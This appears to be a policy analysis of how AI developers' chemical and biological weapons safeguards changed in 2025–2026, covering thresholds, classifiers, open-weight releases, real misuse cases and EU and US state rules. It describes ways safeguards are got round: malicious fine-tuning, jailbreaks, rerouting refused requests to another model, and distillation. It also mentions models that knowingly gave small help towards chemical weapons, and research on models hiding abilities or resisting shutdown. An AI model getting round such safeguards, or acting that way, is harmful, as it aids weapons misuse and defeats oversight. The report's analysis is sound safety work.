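*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique published that September, concluded that the framework "effects very little risk reduction". But it mainly criticized xAI's standard for honesty, which a model could meet by lying slightly less than half the time on a benchmark. It considered the misuse strategy disappointing but much less important.

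xAI has done more since then. By the end of 2025 it had a new policy, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), in which it accepted that advanced models without safeguards could make CBRN weapons easier to develop. The company assessed CBRN capabilities in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), and its June 2026 framework gives particular attention to jailbreaks. All of this happened after the federal reporting duty had ended, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that duty was what made companies take an interest.

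### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

In 2026, Meta joined the companies whose models had triggered a risk threshold. Under its current policy, described in the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model is "high risk" if it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario with a catastrophic outcome. Muse Spark, available by April, probably met that definition in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*. Meta added several layers of protection and judged the remaining risk acceptable, at least for use inside its own assistant, Meta AI.

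Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* also compares Muse Spark with other companies' models on a virology troubleshooting test. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.9%, all more than double the expert average. Despite these similar scores, the companies' risk labels have little in common. Meta called its model likely high risk, OpenAI treats its leading reasoning models as High, and Google said in July that none of its models had reached a critical level. One test can't settle what a model is capable of, but the labels probably differ at least as much because of where each company set its threshold as because of the models.

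Meta had been the leading American champion of openly published weights with its Llama models, but it kept Muse Spark's weights private. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, attributes Muse Spark's design to Meta's product ambitions and describes the company as positioning itself to compete for business customers. Safety may have played some part, but a commercial motive is enough to explain the change. Keeping the weights private allowed Meta to put working filters around a model it thought was dangerous without them.

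In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model could give interactive, expert-level instruction good enough for a non-expert to make and use a CBRN weapon reliably. Read literally, this is weaker than a precautionary rule, because inconclusive results would not require safeguards.

Amazon's Nova Premier model stayed below the threshold, according to an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Amazon still released it with refusal training, content filters and continuous monitoring, according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. These basic protections seem to have become normal for commercial chatbots, whether or not a threshold requires them. They also block much besides weapons advice, so they are weak evidence of how seriously a company takes bioterrorism.

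Microsoft is the hardest of the large companies to assess. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), it promises to watch for early signs of dangerous ability, test more deeply when it sees them, and add security and safety measures where needed. The framework has a CBRN threshold, but Microsoft is not known to have announced that any model crossed it. For years the company mostly sold other developers' models. In June 2026 it launched seven of its own and, for the first time, let outside developers adjust the models' weights (Microsoft AI, *Building a hill-climbing machine*). Such training can weaken a model's refusals, so Microsoft may need its threshold more than it used to.

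| Developer | Threshold | First triggered | Safeguards applied | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic scientific training | May 2025, as a precaution | ASL-3: classifiers, monitoring, weight security | Classifiers still in use, at much lower cost |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat | July 2025, as a precaution | Refusals, two-stage monitor, account bans | High label still applied to leading models |
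| Google DeepMind | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | August 2025, alert threshold only | Blocked answers, monitoring, account bans | Alert reached again in August; critical level not reached |
| Meta | Substantial contribution to a catastrophic scenario | By April 2026, "likely" | Several layers, for use in Meta AI | Remaining risk rated moderate or lower |
| xAI | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions | Does not apply, since the limit is on behaviour | Refusals, filters | CBRN tests reported for Grok 4.20 |
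| Amazon | Expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert make and use a weapon | None known | Refusals, filters, monitoring | Nova Premier judged below the threshold |
| Microsoft | CBRN threshold in its framework | None known | Promised where a model needs them | Framework updated in February |

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, less than three weeks after it put ChatGPT agent behind its strictest protections. Because users can remove the refusals and OpenAI cannot recall the models, it could publish them safely only if it was confident that they would not be very dangerous with every safeguard removed.

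OpenAI therefore attacked its own model before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, called malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the larger model a web browser, and trained it further by rewarding it for doing the tasks well. They wanted to produce the most dangerous version a capable attacker could make, then measure how dangerous it was.

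The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability even after this treatment, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The test was demanding by the standards of 2025, because very few terrorists have access to OpenAI's training software or to people who know how to use it.

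The weak point is the comparison with o3. Two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI gave the High label to GPT-5, which was about as good as o3 in biology. If a model at that level needed the full protections, being worse than o3 leaves a smaller margin than it seems to. One might also expect a company to be more cautious with a release it can never reverse, since attackers' methods will improve and OpenAI can't make gpt-oss users install an update.

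OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would let people do more than they already could with other open models. On most biology tests, OpenAI found an existing open model that scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models without advancing the frontier much, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

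That is a reasonable argument about a single release, since withholding gpt-oss would protect few people if they could download something just as good. It is worrying as a general policy, because if every open developer compares its model with the latest open one, each can call its own small improvement harmless, even though the total could be large. The baselines in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks rule out such comparisons with rivals.

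Many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, for which there is much less public evidence of weapons testing. The Future of Life Institute found no human uplift trial for six developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, but the other four were American. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, may offer a better comparison. It analyses the frameworks of twelve companies, none of them Chinese, although Zhipu promised at Seoul to publish a framework. Chinese developers may well test for these dangers privately, but foreign governments and customers have little way to know.

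This limits what the American safeguards can achieve, because a would-be bioterrorist whom Claude turns away can try a downloaded model that nobody monitors. The classifiers on closed models therefore matter most while those models remain clearly more capable than open ones, and to some extent they only delay misuse until open models catch up. The gpt-oss results suggest that closed models were still clearly ahead in August 2025.

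### Leaving the knowledge out

A safeguard for an open model has to be in the weights. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, reusing filters it had built to keep hazardous CBRN material out of an earlier model's training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly by training language models from scratch with and without documents about dangerous biology, then questioning them on topics that stand in for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge possible completions of a sentence rather than pick from a list of options, those trained without the documents did no better than chance. Their general knowledge hardly suffered.

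The researchers compared filtering with circuit-breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. The two worked about equally well against ordinary questions. Filtering held up better on average against one family of automated attacks. It also survived an attempt to teach the knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand.

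Filtering has a serious gap, however, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Wallace and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model a browser, and an attacker would presumably do the same. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology left in its training data. Filtering also hinders honest researchers, since a developer can switch off a classifier for a vaccine laboratory but can't easily teach a filtered model the knowledge it lacks.

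Even so, this is probably the best use of effort for anyone who intends to publish weights, because it makes a thief's or a terrorist's job harder without the developer's involvement.

### Same change in Washington, different responses

All the American companies lost the same federal reporting duty on the same day, so that loss cannot by itself explain why Anthropic published detailed reports on its safeguards while xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report. The differences must come largely from what the companies' leaders believe, how the companies make money, how many safety staff they have, and how good their models are.

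Developers' stated beliefs about AI risk were a poor guide to how quickly they documented their safeguards. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors and signed the 2023 call for a moratorium, but xAI was the slowest of the leading developers to do so. If developers kept safeguards out of conviction, there has to be some reason why conviction produced so much more at Anthropic than at xAI. Perhaps Musk's fears were never mainly about biological weapons, or perhaps a company racing to catch up does less about whatever its founder fears. Musk was also close to Trump in early 2025, so the change in Washington may have affected xAI differently from its rivals.

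Model ability explains the timing better than federal policy does. Google added protections in August 2025 and Meta in spring 2026, each when its own tests set off a warning, and federal policy on biological weapons did not change at either time. This pattern is consistent with companies following their frameworks, but also with companies copying one another, as Google acted only two weeks after OpenAI. The industry was already converging before then. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), published by the developers' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, described an emerging consensus on a core biosafety threshold.

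METR's list includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, none of which depended on the US government's approval in the way American companies did. Publishing a framework takes little effort, so this is only modest evidence that companies had reasons to make these promises that were largely unrelated to US federal policy.

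## Were the safeguards tightened or loosened after 2025?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened the biological safeguards on the models they were selling. Anthropic also weakened its promises about the more dangerous models it expected to build later. The two changes are easy to confuse because Anthropic sets out both kinds of commitment in one policy. Safeguards already in use cost money and annoy customers. A promise about future safeguards requires little of a company until a model is dangerous enough to trigger it, so the company can drop the promise without changing any of its products.

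### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

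Anthropic's old promise not to loosen its restrictions was weaker than it sounded because it allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could at first loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could do so if even one other developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. OpenAI added its similar clause about rivals six months later.

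Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

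Anthropic also had a practical reason. Some of the protections it had imagined for later models might be impossible for one company to build. RAND had described its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund write that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

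The collective-action argument is plausible for a pause, because a company falls further behind the longer it pauses. It is much less plausible for a classifier, which burdens a company somewhat but lets it keep competing. Anthropic's new policy roughly follows this distinction, since it dropped the promise to pause but kept the classifiers.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. It mainly loosened the security plans for future, more dangerous models. Anthropic had planned to protect the weights of these models against theft by governments, roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels, but now only recommends this to the industry.

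Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. But both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model that was extremely dangerous in biology but mediocre at AI research would trigger neither. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

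Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later came to view it more favourably. They thought dropping the pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible alarm, and a published admission that risk is high will not get the same reaction. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let the promise look more binding than it was.

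However, Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They also valued Anthropic's new roadmap of safety goals and the Risk Report it now publishes every three to six months, which gives its view of the overall danger from its models. Both documents still rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself.

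This verdict seems about right, though perhaps a little generous. A promise that a company would probably have broken is not worth much, but the embarrassment of breaking it was worth something. Williams and Freund's best criticism is that Anthropic did not act on its own argument. If only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing much harder for regulation than they thought it was.

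### The biological promise became firmer

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets separate thresholds for "non-novel" and novel chemical and biological weapons. The non-novel threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and closely resembles the one that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. For models at this level, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve those protections regardless of what its competitors do. Its classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and it must keep its bug bounties, vetted exemptions and security controls.

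This promise is stronger than the one it replaced in one respect. The old promise had an exception that could in principle have let Anthropic use a careless rival as an excuse to weaken even its existing protections, and the new one does not. The new promise is also fairly easy to keep, since Anthropic had already built the protections and made the classifiers much cheaper to run. The company can still rewrite the policy with its board's approval.

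Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer thought these risks likely to result in catastrophe. OpenAI had stopped formally tracking the same two risks in April 2025, so by 2026 both companies' frameworks covered only the chemical and biological parts of CBRN.

The "novel" threshold concerns more capable attackers. In February, a model would cross this threshold if it could significantly help an attacker, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Version 3.3, effective 26 May, lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But it also requires that the model be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, which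 makes the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic said the new wording better tracked the threat it was worried about.

Two weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic believed the model could not substitute for human expertise in developing these weapons. That puts it below the new threshold. It is less clear whether it would have been below the February threshold, because Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

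The timing was similar to that of the footnote Anthropic rewrote eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had less to gain this time. Crossing the novel threshold would mainly have required it to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more kinds of biological work, which it did anyway, and to advise policymakers. The new wording may have spared it from explaining why it lacked the security against state attackers that it recommends to everyone at that level.

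Anthropic was less confident about the non-novel threshold, finding it "difficult to say" whether someone with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make a known kind of weapon. A year after Claude Opus 4, it was therefore still applying protections without having determined whether the model had reached the threshold. The large laboratory trial it had supported did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models came out before the researchers finished.

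Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, did not change the weapons thresholds. According to its changelog, the company must now disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report, but it can show the complete version to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. An April revision had given the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold Anthropic accountable, the power to request outside reviews.

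### OpenAI kept its threshold and applied it more widely

OpenAI did its main loosening in April 2025, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite also added research categories, such as whether a model can hide its abilities or prevent its own shutdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Biological and chemical weapons remained one of the three categories in which OpenAI promised safeguards.

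OpenAI then applied the High label to more models. In 2025, it had protected its leading reasoning models and left the smaller o4-mini below the threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in July 2026 it treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Cheaper models had presumably become capable enough to raise concern. Still, if OpenAI had wanted to save money on safeguards, it might have started by arguing that Luna was harmless.

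OpenAI's next warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), said the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI had used the same reasoning a year earlier when it gave ChatGPT agent the High label for biology.

### From blocking weapons questions to blocking most biology

Until 2026, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, Anthropic began by blocking questions about nearly all of biology. When a classifier detected a question about biology or chemistry, the system usually passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user.

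Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. It had become concerned about well-resourced attackers as well as novices, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the company asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's newest models did better than specialised protein models, although the company had not trained them for the task.

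On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the classifiers after rewriting the rules that separate blocked subjects from permitted ones, consulting experts, and retraining the system. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), about 85% fewer biology questions were sent to a weaker model in testing. People could now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or study for a biology exam. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

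This change loosened the safeguards, which had been very strict. Fable 5 still blocked much more biology in August than Claude Opus 4 did when Anthropic first switched on ASL-3.

For professional biologists, both companies now rely heavily on checking who the user is. Through a verification programme described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, with more permissive safeguards for biological work.

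OpenAI has a similar two-tier arrangement. Under its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations supply information about themselves and their plans to use the company's mainline models (the GPT-6 family by late 2026) for legitimate biological work. The most advanced biological work requires access to a separate model, GPT-Rosalind. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that in May 2026 OpenAI also began paying for vetted outside developers to build biosecurity tools with Rosalind, and offered federal agencies early access.

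Checking identities makes sense because a vaccine researcher and a weapons scientist may ask the same question. It doesn't help if the researcher's institution is the danger, and it works only if the company can tell real institutions from fake ones.

Anthropic also requires most customers to let it store their Mythos-class conversations for 30 days, including business customers who use the models through other companies' services. It does this to find attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier looking at one exchange could miss. Many businesses dislike letting a supplier keep their data, so the requirement hurts Anthropic commercially. Anthropic has since planned an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data kept in the customer's own systems. It let some cybersecurity customers keep their existing exemptions until the alternative was ready.

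### What the safeguards cost biologists

Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to a weaker model for any reason, but for people working in biology, nearly every question triggered one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that AI researchers quickly objected to the switches.

The benefits that outside biologists missed may have been large. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein design experts do parts of drug design about ten times faster. In June, it said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described an access programme for scientists as planned. Two months is a short time in drug development, but Anthropic's own scientists had the model throughout.

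The safeguards hinder other scientists only slightly. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, while Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards, scored 75.3%.

A biologist whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, which is much better than a refusal. A large drug company will probably pass vetting more easily than a small laboratory or an independent researcher. Anthropic defended the tradeoff by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, and conceded that the false alarms would frustrate legitimate users.

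### Do the safeguards stop anyone?

The best public evidence from real use is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons development. Anthropic knew of no other company that had published such evidence from its own platform.

| Research | What the classifiers did | What help Claude gave |
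|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked all the requests about a grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher off the stronger models | Mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, from two weak models |
| How poxviruses evade immunity | Did not block the work | A complete grant application, drafted by Opus 5 in about an hour |
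| Venom toxins, with a stated medical purpose | Largely did not block the work | An atlas of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
| Redesigning several toxins for a national programme | Largely did not block the work | Computational design and progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, but did not claim that the scientists intended harm. The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, though the article notes that the company was unsure of the researchers' aims. In at least two cases, Anthropic's formal reason for the bans was that the users were in countries where it does not offer Claude. The bans are therefore evidence that Anthropic can catch people evading its rules, but they are not evidence that it stopped anyone from building a weapon.

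The chikungunya case shows both the value of the classifiers and their limits. They blocked the dangerous requests and alerted Anthropic's investigators, who found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. But the service's developer had set it up to reroute refused requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator was back within days and the research continued.

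One company's classifier therefore does limited good if another company's model will answer the questions it blocks. Anthropic raised the same collective-action problem about pausing, but didn't use it as a reason to remove its classifiers.

In the bird flu case, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards than Anthropic's leading models. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May 2025 because it was less capable. That decision still looks fairly reasonable, since the company estimated that the two models gave only limited help over thousands of messages. But the standard for a weak model changes each year. Opus 5, for example, drafted the poxvirus application, and it also received the biology questions that were blocked on Fable 5.

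The classifiers worked as designed in the toxin cases. Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were professionals working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably judge a scientist's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology is through programmes for trusted users. The reasoning is sound, though it also supports a product Anthropic sells.

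None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, so they are evidence about the older, narrower protections. None involved a novice, the kind of user ASL-3 was mainly supposed to stop. Anthropic can't tell from its data why. Few novices may try, the classifiers may put them off, or Anthropic may not notice the ones who succeed. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research projects associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

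Developers can also get around the safeguards through distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers. Anthropic said it had disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. The largest, by Alibaba, reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied answers contain little biology. The copy does not have Claude's safeguards, so distillation partly resembles stealing the model's weights, which ASL-3 security was supposed to prevent. Fable 5 also has a classifier for distillation attempts.

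Deliberate attacks on the safeguards are a better test of their robustness, but the results Anthropic published when it launched Fable 5 were for the hacking safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the hacking safeguards, which led the US government to restrict the model for a time, as DIGIT reported. The biology classifiers use the same general approach, so the bypass is a reason for caution about them, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

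The models' own refusals also have gaps. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Refusal training had supposedly covered such requests for years, but they take unfamiliar forms when a model works through a long task on a computer.

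The safeguards probably make misuse slower and less rewarding, especially for people without much skill. In 2025, the UK institute found an attack that evaded every layer of protection on GPT-5, and nothing published since shows that determined experts can no longer do this. The evidence that the safeguards would stop a patient, well-funded team is weak, and Anthropic's cases suggest that such a team would use several companies' models.

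### What the companies let go

Developers did not keep all their safeguards after 2025, so the survival of the biological ones needs its own explanation.

| Risk | Written commitments | Protections in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Kept by both companies | Broader classifiers and vetted access |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Dropped from both frameworks | OpenAI still trained its models to refuse |
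| Persuasion | Dropped from OpenAI's framework | Left to OpenAI's other policies |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic raised its threshold | Risk Reports, with no promise to show that the risk is acceptable |
| Hacking | OpenAI kept its threshold; Anthropic's policy no longer mentions it | New classifiers and vetted access at Anthropic |

OpenAI's policy on persuasion is the clearest case of a company weakening one safeguard while keeping its biological ones. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to measure how well its models could change people's minds. The most extreme level was a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. A model at that extreme level would be dangerous enough to deserve tests before release, even if one can argue that propaganda calls for a response from society more than from any one developer.

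Political pressure might explain part of this difference. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan called for removing references to misinformation, but not weapons, from federal guidance on AI risk. However, OpenAI made its change three months earlier, and persuasion is also very hard to measure, so politics may have had little to do with it.

Anthropic's treatment of automated AI research is a closer comparison because the company faced the same kind of uncertainty as it had in biology. Its old policy set a threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that this was getting harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with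 a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

Anthropic switched on its biological protections in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the biological threshold. When it was nearly unable to rule out the AI research threshold, it moved that threshold instead. The company had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its Risk Reports continue that work, but it no longer promises to show that the risk is acceptable.

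A company's written framework can be a poor guide to what it does. Anthropic's old policy listed cyber operations only as something the company was actively assessing, and the new one omitted them. Yet its protections against hacking became much stronger, because its models had become much better at hacking.

The safeguards that companies kept or expanded are mostly ones that let them keep selling their models. A classifier can block some questions without preventing a model's release, whereas a promise to pause, or to wait for security that can withstand a hostile government, could stop the release altogether. Anthropic said it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked because waiting for better classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

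## Did European and state rules take the place of federal pressure?

European and state rules came into force too late to have compelled the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI switched on in May and July 2025. They could matter more for what has happened since, because the largest developers now have legal duties to assess whether their models could help with CBRN weapons, write down how they will handle the risk, and follow that plan. But none of these rules seems to explicitly require a classifier, and most of them hold a company to standards it sets for itself.

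### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI generally and places special duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

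Those details are in the Code of Practice, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it in some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

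The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out four steps for developers. The first is to identify the risks their model poses. Developers have some freedom in this, but they must include four risks: CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of human control and large-scale manipulation. The CBRN risk includes making such weapons significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use, and making an attack significantly more damaging, so it covers help for experts as well as novices.

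Next the developer has to analyse each risk by testing the model with methods that are at least state of the art and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Human uplift studies, such as Anthropic's planning trial, are one suitable method, but a developer can choose others.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For CBRN weapons, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests understate what the model can do or people get around the safeguards. This is close to the reasoning behind precautionary activation.

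If the risk is too high, the developer has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on sale. Biden's order had no such requirements. The developer draws up the tiers and makes the judgement itself, which is an obvious weakness.

The safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them through further training. The developer must also name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and an outside group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

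Developers report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. By the time a model goes on sale, the developer must normally have sent a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The developer updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed. If a model contributes to someone's death, the developer must report it within ten days of learning that the model was involved.

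The AI Office therefore receives much more information than the Commerce Department would have received under Biden's order. The public sees only summaries, which developers publish only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risk.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model or order a company to reduce a risk. The EU later postponed its main rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the delay did not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

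### Who signed the Code

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere signed the whole Code. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It announced this on 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must therefore find its own way of meeting the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The rules on weapons were apparently easier for xAI to accept than the rules on copyright or paperwork.

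Meta refused to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025)). Meta was still subject to the Act, and it added chemical and biological safeguards to Muse Spark in 2026. Its case is therefore useful for testing whether companies adopted safeguards because they had signed the Code, but much less useful for testing whether they did so because of European law.

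### What California, New York and Illinois require

In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
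| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same, and register with a state office | The same, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

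The three laws are deliberately similar. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order used the same threshold for most models, and New York chose it too. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Very few startups earn that much, although Sacks had complained that state regulation was hurting startups.

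California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few listed ways, the first of which is giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. New York's definition is similar, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), which compared the two acts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says all three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations.

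Under California law, information doesn't count towards a catastrophic risk if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse what its model reveals by showing that a rival's chatbot reveals it too. Anthropic's first policy also ruled out this excuse.

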